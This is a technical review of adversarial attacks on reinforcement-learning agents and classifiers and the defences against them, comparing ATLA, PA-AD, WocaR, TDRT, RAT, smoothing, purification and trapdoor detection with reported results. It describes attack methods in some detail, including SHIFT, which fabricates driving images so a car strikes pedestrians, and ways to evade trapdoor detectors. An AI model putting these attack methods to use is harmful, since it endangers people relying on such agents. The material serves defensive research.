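Like Qiaoben and colleagues' two-stage attack, PA-AD uses targeted pushes to minimise reward, but PA-AD's director trains with the actor in place, so it learns which pushes the victim will follow. The actor needs white-box access, which designers have when they train their own agents. PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the attacker. The table shows each robot's average return under the most damaging of five attacks. The ATLA results are for its strongest version.

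| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 856 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 1,042 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,512 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | −1,296 | 220 | 2,986 |

PA-ATLA did best on all four robots, but the results also show that an agent trained against one attacker can do much worse against another. The ATLA-trained Ant earned 3,765 against the kind of attacker it had trained with but only 220 against PA-AD. PA-ATLA's Hopper, which had trained against PA-AD, earned 2,521 against it but 1,529 against the older learned attacker.

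The designer must also assume that the attacker wants to lower the agent's reward, because that is what the simulated attacker learns to do.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training a second agent roughly doubles the cost of ATLA and PA-ATLA. Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR, avoids this by calculating how badly an attack could go. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. WocaR adds a second critic, which estimates the return under the worst attack:

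$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that some permitted false observation could trigger there. Suppose the agent would normally turn left at $s'$, which is worth 10, but a false observation could make it turn right, which is worth 0. The ordinary critic assigns a value of 10 to reaching $s'$ and the second critic assigns 0, so the agent learns to avoid $s'$ if it has a safer alternative.

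WocaR uses convex relaxation to find $A_{\text{adv}}$. The relaxation may include actions that no attacker could trigger, so solving the equation exactly with this larger set would give a lower bound on the true worst case. The agent then trains to choose actions that score well with both critics. WocaR also includes a smoothing penalty that gives more weight to states where the best and worst actions have very different values, such as the moment in Pong when the ball reaches the paddle.

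Liang and colleagues report that on Walker2d, WocaR earned 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training data and running time. In the Atari game BankHeist, the PA-AD attack cut an undefended agent's score from 1,308 to 102. Under the same attack, a WocaR agent scored 754 and an agent trained with smoothing alone scored 489.

The designer does not have to train an attacker, but the $\min$ in the formula rests on the same assumption, that the worst action is the one that loses the most reward.

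### Minimising regret

An agent that maximises its worst-case reward may give up a lot of ordinary reward for a little protection. An alternative is to minimise regret, which Yamabe and colleagues define as the difference between the victim's unattacked and attacked rewards. Suppose one policy earns 10 without an attack and 4 with one, and another earns 8 and 3. The first has the better worst case, but the second has the lower regret, 5 instead of 6. A policy that always earns nothing has zero regret, so a designer can't rely on regret alone.

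*Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces RAD, which looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all possible attackers. Regret in RAD depends on the observed state because the deployed agent never sees the true state.

Minimax regret is awkward to compute. Q-learning and similar methods calculate the value of a long plan from the values of its parts. This works for reward because the rest of the best plan is still the best plan from whatever state the agent has reached. Minimax regret lacks this property, so RAD uses an approximation called cumulative contradictory expected regret.

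One version of RAD optimises the approximation without reference to any particular attacker. Another, RAD-CHT, simulates rounds in which the agent and attackers respond to each other, so that the agent prepares for a range of strong attackers.

### Guaranteed minimum rewards

Good results against known attacks don't rule out a stronger attack, so certified defences add a proof. For agents with a short list of actions, convex relaxation can prove that no false observation within the attacker's limits would change a particular decision. Zhang and colleagues report the share of decisions they could certify this way. One of their Pong agents, trained with a gradient search, kept a perfect score of 21 under attack, although convex relaxation could not certify any of its decisions.

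Certifying each decision separately does not directly certify the reward. Liang and colleagues point out that an action can look safe now but lead to a state where the next attack does great harm. They credit two other groups with adapting randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification, to certify trained agents.

In randomised smoothing, the agent adds random noise to every observation before acting on it. An attacker's small change then gets partly lost in the noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the agent earns at least $\tau$ with probability $p$ when nobody attacks. If the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a combined Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$, the agent still earns at least $\tau$ with probability no lower than

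$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $p = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = \sigma$, the guaranteed probability is 74%. If $\epsilon = 2\sigma$, it falls to 36%. More noise gives a better guarantee for the same $p$, but it also makes the agent's task harder and so tends to lower $p$.

This budget covers the whole episode, so an attacker who spreads the changes evenly over 100 steps can make each one at most a tenth of $\epsilon$ long.

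### Working out the true state

The agent can also try to see through the false observation. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, start from the fact that if the attacker can move an observation by at most $\epsilon$, the true state must lie within $\epsilon$ of what the agent sees. Their agent chooses the action with the best worst case over all these candidates:

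$$\pi(\tilde{s}) = \arg\max_{a}\;\min_{\bar{s}\in B_\epsilon(\tilde{s})} Q(\bar{s},a),$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the observation and each $\bar{s}$ is a state that could have produced it.

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of numbered squares, and an attacker can misreport its position by up to one square. The agent observes square 5, so it may be on 4, 5 or 6. Moving right is worth 10 from squares 4 and 5, but −10 from square 6, where it leads into a pit. Moving left is worth 2 from any of them. The pessimistic agent moves left because the worst outcome is 2, compared with −10 for moving right.

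Memory can make the agent less cautious. Sun and Zheng's agent keeps a belief, which is the set of states consistent with everything it has observed and done. If it knows it was on square 2 or 3 and then moved one square right, it must now be on 3 or 4. Of these, only square 4 fits the new observation, so the agent can safely move right.

For larger tasks, a neural network with memory produces a set of guesses about the true state. For games with images, Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures, and train it on images from unattacked play. When the agent receives an image that may be false, it adds a little noise, and the model removes that noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes. This is called purification, and the purified images serve as the agent's belief. It works because small changes to individual pixels nearly always produce an image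 that the game could never display.

The purifying agent did not need to be trained for the exact attack budget. Sun and Zheng trained it for attacks of 1/255 and tested it at 15/255, where it scored at least 18 out of 21 in Pong under every attack. Agents trained with SA-PPO's counterpart for Atari, or with WocaR, scored −20 or worse. In an ablation under PA-AD, purification alone scored 18.8 and the worst-case rule alone −21, so purification accounted for nearly all of the defence's success in Pong. But on a map with a continuous range of positions, where false positions look as plausible as true ones, the belief alone earned 46, the worst-case rule alone −71, and the two together 176.

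Purification slows down every decision because it runs a diffusion model, and the more accurate of the two versions lowered the clean score in Freeway, another Atari game, from 34 to 28.8.

Sun and Zheng used worst-case reasoning both to learn $Q$ and to choose actions. In 2026, Venkatesh and colleagues tested the two uses separately by running each learned $Q$ with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary greedy rule, which assumes the observation is correct. Their main test was a 5 × 5 grid with 500 training runs, in which the attacker could misreport the agent's position by one square. They scored each agent by its lowest return across 21 learned attackers and one test without an attack. With the same pessimistically learned $Q$, the worst-case rule beat the greedy rule in 89.6% of runs. Learning $Q$ pessimistically helped less often, in 65.4% of runs when the worst-case rule was used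 either way. A designer who trains an agent pessimistically but deploys it with the greedy rule, which takes less computation, therefore can't expect to keep most of the protection.

On this grid, the agent using the worst-case rule did very badly when nobody was attacking, with an average return of −687 compared with 7 for ordinary Q-learning. The agent could usually narrow its position down only to three or four squares, some of which might be next to a bomb, and in 70% of unattacked episodes it wandered until it reached the 1,000-step limit. In 268 of the 500 runs, it did worse without an attacker than against any of the 21 attackers.

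Pessimism lowered the agent's score without an attack much less on a continuous version of the grid, where the budget was small relative to the map. The pessimistic agent scored 3.7 without an attack, compared with 4.1 for ordinary Q-learning. Against an attacker that searched for the most harmful false positions, it scored 2.0, compared with −20.8 for ordinary Q-learning.

Sun and Zheng suspect that no single fixed policy is best against every attack. Yamabe and colleagues describe one response, in which the designer prepares several robust policies and the agent switches between them based on the rewards it earned in earlier episodes.

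### False observations outside the budget

Nearly all of these defences assume that a false observation is numerically close to the true one. Sun, Liu and colleagues argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this assumption makes the defences look better than they are, because small changes to pixels rarely change what a picture shows. In their driving simulator, the pedestrians on a crossing remain visible even when the attacker changes every pixel by up to 15/255.

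The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model to generate false pictures of the scene. One version removes the pedestrians and leaves the rest much as it was. The other shows the car a consistent but imaginary journey in which it has already passed the crossing. In both cases the car drives on and hits somebody. The driving agent's own value estimates guide the diffusion model towards pictures that lead to harmful actions, and a second network steers it away from pictures that look unrealistic. The model also uses the agent's recent observations, so that each false picture follows plausibly from the last.

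SHIFT cut agents' returns by more than half in several environments and broke every defence in the tests, including purification. A purifier removes whatever doesn't belong in a normal picture, so it finds nothing to remove from a picture of an empty crossing. SHIFT's pictures also fall outside the set $B(s)$ that smoothing and worst-case training use, so those methods' guarantees don't cover them. The attacker does need a lot of access, though. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the agent's policy and defences and sees the true state in real time.

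### The defences side by side

| Defence | What it protects | Does training simulate an attacker? | What the designer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (classifiers) | Correct label | Yes, with a gradient search on each image | Budget |
| SA-PPO | Action stability | No, but it searches for or bounds the largest change in action | Budget |
| ATLA | Reward | Yes, with a learned attacker | Budget; attacker wants to lower reward |
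| PA-ATLA | Reward | Yes, with a learned director and a gradient-based actor | Budget; attacker wants to lower reward |
| WocaR | Reward, plus action stability | No, it calculates the worst case | Budget; attacker wants to lower reward |
| RAD | Regret | Only in the RAD-CHT version | Attacker wants to increase regret |
| Randomised smoothing (agents) | Reward, with a proven minimum | No | Total budget for the episode |
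| Pessimistic Q-learning with beliefs | Reward | Yes, with a search for the most harmful observation | Budget; attacker wants to lower reward |
| Pessimistic Q-learning with purification | Reward | Yes, with a gradient search | What unattacked images look like; no exact budget |

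## How do defences against steering work?

Designers who want to prevent steering usually don't know the attacker's target. They can try to limit how far any attacker could change the system's behaviour, or guess which targets attackers will choose and train the system to resist those. For classifiers, designers have also tried planting decoys that catch an attacker's search for an input that gets a chosen label.

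### Limiting the attacker's gain without knowing the target

Time-Discounted Robust Training (TDRT) is Yamabe and colleagues' defence for reinforcement-learning agents. The ideal objective from earlier penalises the attacker's gain with a weight $\lambda$, but the designer can't compute that gain without knowing the attacker's reward function $R_{\text{tgt}}$, so TDRT replaces it with an upper bound that depends only on the agent's own policy. The derivation has four steps.

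**1. Express the gain as a change in behaviour.** Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\, a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The gain is then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,R_{\text{tgt}}(s,a).$$

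**2. Remove the unknown reward.** If $R_{\text{tgt}}$ always lies between $-\bar R$ and $\bar R$, the gain is at most $\frac{2\bar R}{1-\gamma}$ times the total variation distance between $\rho_{\pi\circ\nu}$ and $\rho_\pi$. This bound depends on the attacker's target only through the size of its rewards. Yamabe and colleagues' theorem assumes only an upper limit on $R_{\text{tgt}}$, but the proof needs a lower one too. Without a lower limit, the attacker's reward could be −1,000 whenever the agent disobeys, and a small change in behaviour would produce a large gain.

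**3. Apply Pinsker's inequality.** The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum p\ln(p/q)$ is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is easier to split into time steps. Pinsker's inequality says that $D_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, so

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{\sqrt2\,\bar R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\pi\circ\nu})}.$$

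**4. Split the divergence into steps.** Let $k_t$ be the average KL divergence between the agent's normal and attacked choices of action at step $t$, taken over the states it would reach without an attack. The world responds to actions in the same way whether or not there is an attacker, so by step $t$ the two courses of behaviour can differ by at most $k_0 + k_1 + \dots + k_t$. A lapse at step $j$ therefore counts at step $j$ and at every later step. Those steps have a combined weight of $(1-\gamma)(\gamma^j+\gamma^{j+1}+\dots)=\gamma^j$, which gives

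$$\text{gain} \le \frac{\sqrt2\,\bar R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\sum_t \gamma^t k_t}.$$

The designer can estimate everything under the square root from ordinary runs of the agent and a search over false observations.

### Which constant is right?

Yamabe and colleagues bound $(\text{gain}/\sqrt2\bar R)^2$. The constant in front of $\sum_t\gamma^t k_t$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ in their main text and $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ at the end of their proof. In the proof, they multiply returns by $1-\gamma$. On that scale a constant of 1 is enough, so both printed bounds are true but looser than necessary. For the ordinary discounted return, which they define at the start of the paper, the constant has to be $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so both printed constants are too small.

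A small example confirms this. Suppose a vehicle chooses between roads A and B at step 0, with even odds, and then stays on its road forever. The attacker's reward at each step is +1 on road B and −1 on road A. With $\gamma=0.9$, the attacker's total discounted reward is 10 on road B and −10 on road A. An attack that raises the chance of road B from 50% to 60% therefore gains $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$, and the quantity to be bounded is $(2/\sqrt2)^2=2$. The divergence $k_0$ is about 0.0204, and all later divergences are zero.

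| Constant | Value at $\gamma=0.9$ | Bound | Is it at least 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ | 5.3 | 0.11 | No |
| $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 | 0.20 | No |
| $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ | 100 | 2.04 | Yes |

The error doesn't affect the training method, because the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$ anyway. It would matter to anyone who used the printed bound as a guarantee.

Even the corrected bound is informative only for agents whose action probabilities barely change under attack. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, no attacker can gain more than 200 against any agent. If an attack shifts a 50/50 choice by ten percentage points at every step, the bound is also about 200, so it adds no information. A one-point shift gives a bound of about 20. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that TDRT has no certified guarantee.

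### The penalty and the training loop

TDRT trains the agent to maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\sum_{t}\gamma^t \max_{\hat s\in B(s_t)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where the sum runs over a batch of states that the agent has visited. Searching for the single worst false observation is enough, because an attacker who picks at random among several can't produce a larger divergence than the worst of them. For a robot whose actions follow a bell curve with a fixed spread, the KL term is exactly SA-PPO's smoothing penalty. TDRT is therefore SA-PPO with each state's penalty multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

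Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Run the agent without an attacker and record each state together with its time step.
2. For a batch of these states, use convex relaxation to find an upper limit on how far any permitted false observation could move the agent's choice of action.
3. Multiply each limit by $\gamma^t$, add them up, multiply by $\lambda$ and subtract the result from the usual PPO objective.
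4. Adjust the network to raise this total. The response to the true state stays fixed in the penalty, so the update pulls the response to the false observation towards it and not the other way round.

Step 3 of the published pseudocode adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would train the agent to be as easily misled as possible. The objective in the main text has the right sign, so this is presumably a misprint.

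TDRT doesn't train an attacker, which keeps its training time fairly short. On a task where a robot arm closes a window, training took 4.5 hours, compared with 2.2 for an undefended agent, 3.8 for SA-PPO and 8.0 for PA-ATLA.

As with SA-PPO, the designer still has to choose $B(s)$.

### Why early steps count for more

In the example with two roads, suppose the vehicle reaches the junction at step 10 instead of step 0, and the attacker gets no reward before then. The same shift from 50% to 60% now gains the attacker only $2\times0.9^{10}$, or about 0.70. TDRT's penalty for the shift falls in the same proportion, to 35% of what it was.

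The discount is meant to protect clean performance. Yamabe and colleagues argue that smoothing an agent equally at all times restricts it too much late in an episode. In their main tests, TDRT agents scored on average 28.2% higher on their own tasks than SA-PPO agents and were similarly robust to steering.

Some of that advantage could come from a weaker penalty overall. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma^t$ averages about 0.2 over 500 steps, so at the same $\lambda$, TDRT applies roughly a fifth as much smoothing as SA-PPO. A fair comparison has to vary $\lambda$ for both methods, as Yamabe and colleagues did on four tasks.

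The weight $\gamma^t$ is right for an attacker who discounts the future at the same rate as the agent, but many attackers won't. For example, someone who wants a delivery vehicle to end its trip at a certain shop cares only about the last few turns, which TDRT protects least.

The experiments themselves also appear to add up reward over each episode without a discount. If every step of an $H$-step episode counts equally, the derivation above works in the same way, but a lapse at step $t$ has the weight $1-t/H$, the share of the episode that remains. The two sets of weights differ greatly in the second half of a long episode:

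| Step of 500 | TDRT's weight ($\gamma=0.99$) | Weight without a discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Early lapses still matter more without a discount, so Yamabe and colleagues' main idea holds, but the penalty should fall linearly, not exponentially. The mismatch may do less harm in practice than the table suggests, because the agent's network doesn't receive the time step as an input. If the agent meets similar states early and late, smoothing from the early visits carries over to the later ones. This doesn't help with states that occur only near the end of a task.

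### Is the early-step result special to steering?

Early steps are also important when defending against an attacker who only wants to do damage. The theorem of Yamabe and colleagues holds for every bounded $R_{\text{tgt}}$, and if $R_{\text{tgt}}=-R$, the attacker's gain is exactly the reward that the agent loses, so the same weights $\gamma^t$ apply. This contradicts their description of the importance of early steps as an insight unique to defending against behaviour-targeted attacks.

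Zhang and colleagues' earlier bound on lost reward doesn't include time because it uses the single most vulnerable state, whenever the agent reaches it. The two bounds differ because of how they treat time, not because of the attackers' goals. Zhang and colleagues' bound also depends on the reward function only through its largest value, so a version of it should hold for steering as well.

Yamabe and colleagues' additional experiments support this reading. They tested TDRT against reward-minimisation attacks, in which the attacker's target policy had learned from the agent's own reward with its sign reversed. The table gives each agent's reward on its own task without an attack and under the most damaging one.

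| Task | Undefended | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,720 / 850 | 4,268 / 3,318 | 4,612 / 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,680 / 160 | 2,963 / 2,826 | 3,577 / 2,981 |
| Hopper | 3,290 / 820 | 3,198 / 1,579 | 3,214 / 1,345 |
| Maze, 8 × 8 | 0.93 / 0.12 | 0.93 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Maze, 16 × 16 | 0.92 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.74 |

SA-PPO held up slightly better under attack on three tasks and TDRT on two, but the gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes. TDRT also kept more of the agent's clean performance on Ant and HalfCheetah. The steering tests showed much the same pattern. TDRT is better described as a form of smoothing than as a defence specific to steering, since it works against both kinds of attacker. Its advantage is that it gives up less clean performance.

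### Training against a simulated steering attacker

The designer can instead pick a target and train the agent against an attacker who pursues it. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, do this with an attack of their own. RAT is meant for attackers who can recognise the behaviour they want but can't easily write it down as a policy or a reward function. It has three parts, which learn at the same time:

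- **A reward model.** The attacker looks at pairs of short clips of behaviour and says which is closer to what they want. The model $\hat r$ learns to give the preferred clip a higher total score.
- **An intention policy.** This is an ordinary agent that learns to earn as much of $\hat r$ as possible. Nobody restricts it to the victim's responses, so it can show what the desired behaviour looks like.
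- **An adversary.** This chooses false observations that bring the victim's actions as close as possible to the intention policy's. A weighting function, which RAT also learns, makes the adversary concentrate on the states that matter most for the attack.

In the experiments, a script that knew the true reward for the target task stood in for the human judge and supplied 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons per task. When Bai and colleagues removed the intention policy, the attack's success rate at making a robot arm open a tap fell from 84% to zero.

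RAT-ATLA defends an agent by using the RAT attack in ATLA's training loop, so the simulated attacker tries to make the agent behave in a particular way instead of trying to lower its reward.

RAT-WocaR avoids running an attacker during training. Bai and colleagues describe it only in outline, as estimating the intention policy's reward directly and minimising it. They give no formula, but a natural one is WocaR's second critic with the attacker's learned reward in place of the agent's, and a maximum in place of the minimum:

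$$\overline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\overline{Q}(s',a')\right].$$

This critic would estimate how much of their goal the attacker could achieve from each state. The agent would then learn to keep that estimate low while doing its own task.

Bai and colleagues tested the two defences on four robot-arm tasks against three attackers: RAT, PA-AD and the learned attacker from ATLA. The table gives the average reward across the three attackers.

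| Task | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a door | 545 | 497 | 668 | 607 |
| Unlock a door | 385 | 389 | 615 | 559 |
| Open a tap | 522 | 466 | 465 | 1,541 |
| Close a tap | 825 | 538 | 947 | 2,052 |

RAT-WocaR beat both older defences on all four tasks. RAT-ATLA did so on three, but on opening a tap it scored slightly below both.

These results are weak evidence about steering. The scores appear to be the agents' rewards on their own tasks, since Bai and colleagues treat higher numbers as better. A high score shows that the agent kept working under attack, but we can't tell from a low score whether the attacker got the behaviour they wanted. The scores are also low. Yamabe and colleagues' fully trained agents earned between about 3,800 and 4,800 on the same four tasks without an attack, so many of the defended agents were probably failing, although the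 two experiments differ in other ways.

Training against a chosen target also doesn't solve the problem of unknown targets. RAT makes a feared behaviour easier to describe, because comparing clips is easier than writing a reward function, but the designer still has to think of the behaviour first.

Yamabe and colleagues describe TDRT as, to their knowledge, the first defence designed specifically for behaviour-targeted attacks. RAT-ATLA and RAT-WocaR also train agents with a steering attacker in mind, but Yamabe and colleagues' experiments don't include either, so these two papers don't show which approach resists steering better. Other recent work addresses attackers who plant the unwanted behaviour during training. For example, *BehaviorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against backdoors in agents that are already running.

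### Protecting chosen pairs of labels

Guessing the target is more practical for a classifier, because the designer often knows which mistakes are dangerous. For a malware detector, mistaking a malicious program for a harmless one does more damage than the reverse. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) lets the designer put such judgements into a cost matrix $C$. The entry $C_{jj'}$ is the harm done if an attacker makes the classifier label an image of class $j$ as class $j'$, and it is zero if the designer doesn't care about that mistake.

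The method builds on certified training. For an image $x$ of class $j$, convex relaxation gives a lower limit $m_{j'}(x)$ on the gap between the scores of $j$ and $j'$ after any change within the budget. If $m_{j'}(x)$ is positive, no permitted attack can turn the image into a $j'$. Training then minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty, which for each image is proportional to

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j'} C_{jj'}\,e^{-m_{j'}(x)}\Big).$$

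For the cat image from earlier, the guaranteed gaps are 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 for "dog" and 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 for "truck". If only "truck" has a cost of 1, the penalty is $\log(1+e^{-2.5})$, or about 0.08, and training hardly changes the classifier. If only "dog" has a cost of 1, the penalty is about 0.97, and training changes the classifier much more to widen that gap.

Zhang and Evans compared cost-sensitive training with ordinary certified training, which treats every wrong label alike. They used handwritten digits with a budget of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and small colour photographs with a budget of 2/255. The middle columns of the table give the share of relevant images that each method failed to certify against the chosen attacks. The last column gives the share of all images that the cost-sensitive model mislabelled without an attack. The ordinary certified model mislabelled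 3.39% of the digits and 31.80% of the photographs.

| Attacks that matter | Label pairs | Uncertified, ordinary training | Uncertified, cost-sensitive | Errors without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.00% |
| Any digit read as 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.29% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.37% |
| Any odd digit misread | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.30% |
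| Frog read as bird | 1 | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |
| Any animal read as a vehicle | 24 | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |

The improvement is largest when the designer wants to protect only a few pairs. Protecting one pair of digits cut the uncertified share by about 90%, but protecting half of all the pairs cut it by about 30%. Ordinary certified training uses much of a network's limited capacity to prevent mistakes that no attacker would want to cause, and the cost matrix frees that capacity to prevent the others.

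Costs can also vary in size. Zhang and Evans imagine a forger who alters the digits on a cheque and profits more from a larger change. They set the cost of reading digit $i$ as a larger digit $j$ to $(i-j)^2$. Their training reduced the average certified cost per image from 2.245 to 0.947.

The guarantee against steering covers only the targets on the list. The penalty leaves out every pair with a cost of zero, so it may do little to stop an attacker who finds a useful mistake that the designer overlooked. The experiments used small networks because the certification method didn't scale to large ones.

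### Decoys that expose the attacker

The trapdoor defence accepts that attackers will find some way to reach their chosen label and tries to control which way they find. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, plant an artificial weakness for each label they want to protect, and then watch for inputs that exploit it. The designer proceeds as follows:

1. For each protected label $t$, choose a trapdoor $\Delta_t$, a faint pattern such as five small squares of random noise scattered across the image.
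2. Train the classifier to label normal images correctly, but to answer $t$ whenever an image contains $\Delta_t$.
3. Record the trapdoor's signature $S_t$, which is the average activity in a late layer of the network when the pattern is present.
4. Whenever the deployed classifier answers $t$, compare the activity in that layer with $S_t$. If the two are too similar, flag the input as an attack.

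In the first two steps, the model's owner plants a backdoor, just as an attacker would. This works as a defence because a targeted attacker follows the gradient towards a low loss on label $t$, and the trapdoor creates a large, easily reached region where that loss is low. The search tends to end there, and the resulting image produces activity much like the trapdoor's.

Shan and colleagues tested the defence on digits, traffic signs, small photographs and faces, against six targeted attack methods. Without the detector, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The detector caught more than 94% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of normal images. Protecting every label increased training time by at most half and had little effect on accuracy.

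Trapdoors are better suited to stopping steering attacks than degradation attacks. Each trapdoor is placed to catch an attacker searching for a particular label. An untargeted attacker can settle for any wrong label, and may reach one without going near its trapdoor. Shan and colleagues' main tests don't show how often this happens, because they included only targeted attacks.

The defence also depends on the attacker's ignorance. The 94% figure comes from attackers who didn't know that the model contained trapdoors. Shan and colleagues prove that an image will probably reach the target label if it produces internal activity similar to a trapdoor's, but they don't prove that every successful attack must produce such activity. An attacker who can estimate the signature $S_t$ could search for an image that reaches label $t$ but produces activity unlike $S_t$.

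Shan and colleagues tested the defence against several adaptive attacks of their own, and it withstood them. Shortly before publication, they worked with an outside collaborator to design attacks aimed at the trapdoors' weak points. These attacks weakened the defence, and the paper offers only preliminary ideas for repairing it.

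## Do defences against degradation stop an attacker who steers a control agent?

Most defences against degradation do little to stop steering, but policy smoothing, which trains an agent to act steadily, stops much of it. The main evidence is an experiment in which Yamabe and colleagues tried to make simulated robot arms do the opposite of what they had learned. Agents trained against reward-minimising attackers mostly remained easy to steer. Agents trained with policy smoothing were much harder to steer, though some became worse at their own tasks.

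### Ten tasks for a robot arm

The experiment used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks in which an agent controls a robot arm. The agent receives 39 numbers describing the scene and outputs four that control the arm's next movement. Yamabe and colleagues chose five pairs of opposite tasks: opening and closing a window, a drawer and a tap, pressing and pulling a handle, and locking and unlocking a door. In each test, the agent had learned one task of a pair and the attacker wanted it to do the other. The attack budget was 0.3, as described earlier.

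Each arm faced six attacks:

- Random noise within the budget, as a baseline.
- A gradient search at every step for the false observation that brings the arm's next movement closest to the target policy's. This needs white-box access.
- The learned attacker from ATLA, retrained to earn reward on the attacker's task instead of reducing the arm's own reward.
- PA-AD, retrained in the same way.
- Two versions of the Behaviour Imitation Attack (BIA), which learns from recordings of the desired behaviour.

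BIA is Yamabe and colleagues' own attack. The attacker first records the desired task, for example by running an agent that has learned it. One network then learns to distinguish these recordings from the behaviour of the attacked arm, while another learns to choose false observations that make the two hard to tell apart. The attacker doesn't need the arm's parameters or a reward function for the target task. One version of BIA also doesn't need to see the arm's actions, and did almost as well as the other. The main tests used 20 recorded episodes, but four gave similar results.

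On three of the ten tasks, even an undefended arm was hard to steer. No attack made it open the drawer in any of 50 episodes, and the best attacks made it open the window or the tap only 12% of the time. Results on these tasks are weak evidence of whether a defence prevents successful attacks, although they can show that a defence has made the arm easier to steer.

The table gives the best success rate against an undefended arm, followed by the highest attack reward any of the six attacks achieved against each kind of agent. Each reward is an average over 50 episodes, and a lower reward is better for the defender. An agent trained to do the attacker's task earns about 3,800 to 4,900.

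| Attacker's task | Success, no defence | No defence | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAD | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 100% | 4,505 | 4,270 | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Open window | 12% | 566 | 586 | 671 | 501 | 295 | 272 | 254 |
| Close drawer | 100% | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open drawer | 0% | 1,556 | 1,158 | 954 | 736 | 579 | 403 | 378 |
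| Close tap | 68% | 3,409 | 4,108 | 4,012 | 2,235 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
| Open tap | 12% | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,358 | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Press handle | 100% | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,318 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 1,928 |
| Pull handle | 100% | 4,268 | 532 | 512 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 | 7 |
| Lock door | 50% | 2,043 | 1,020 | 992 | 712 | 562 | 478 | 487 |
| Unlock door | 68% | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 | 691 |

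These figures come from the paper's summary, which in a few places disagrees with the full results in its appendix. The largest discrepancy is for TDRT on pressing the handle, where the summary gives 1,928. In the full results, the retrained ATLA attacker earned 4,067, not far below the 4,625 it earned with no defence, so TDRT failed on two tasks rather than one. There are smaller discrepancies for ATLA on closing the window (4,378 in the full results) and PA-ATLA on opening the tap (2,832), but neither changes the overall conclusion.

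Adversarial training can help against steering, but a designer who doesn't know the attacker's target can't know whether it will. ATLA cut the attack reward for pulling the handle from 4,268 to 532 and halved it for locking the door, and PA-ATLA did about as well on those two tasks. But in the window results, ATLA reduced the attack reward only from 4,505 to 4,270, and on both tap tasks it made the arm easier to steer than with no defence. In slides for their conference talk, Yamabe and colleagues call adversarial training ineffective against steering, which is fair for the window results but not for the handle and door results.

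### How much did the attackers gain over random noise?

An attack can earn a reward of several hundred and still fail, because Meta-World rewards partial progress, such as moving the arm towards the right object. Random noise provides a rough baseline. The next table averages the full results over all ten tasks, so it includes the higher figure for TDRT.

| Defence | Own task, no attack | Attack reward, random noise | Attack reward, strongest attack |
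|---|---|---|---|
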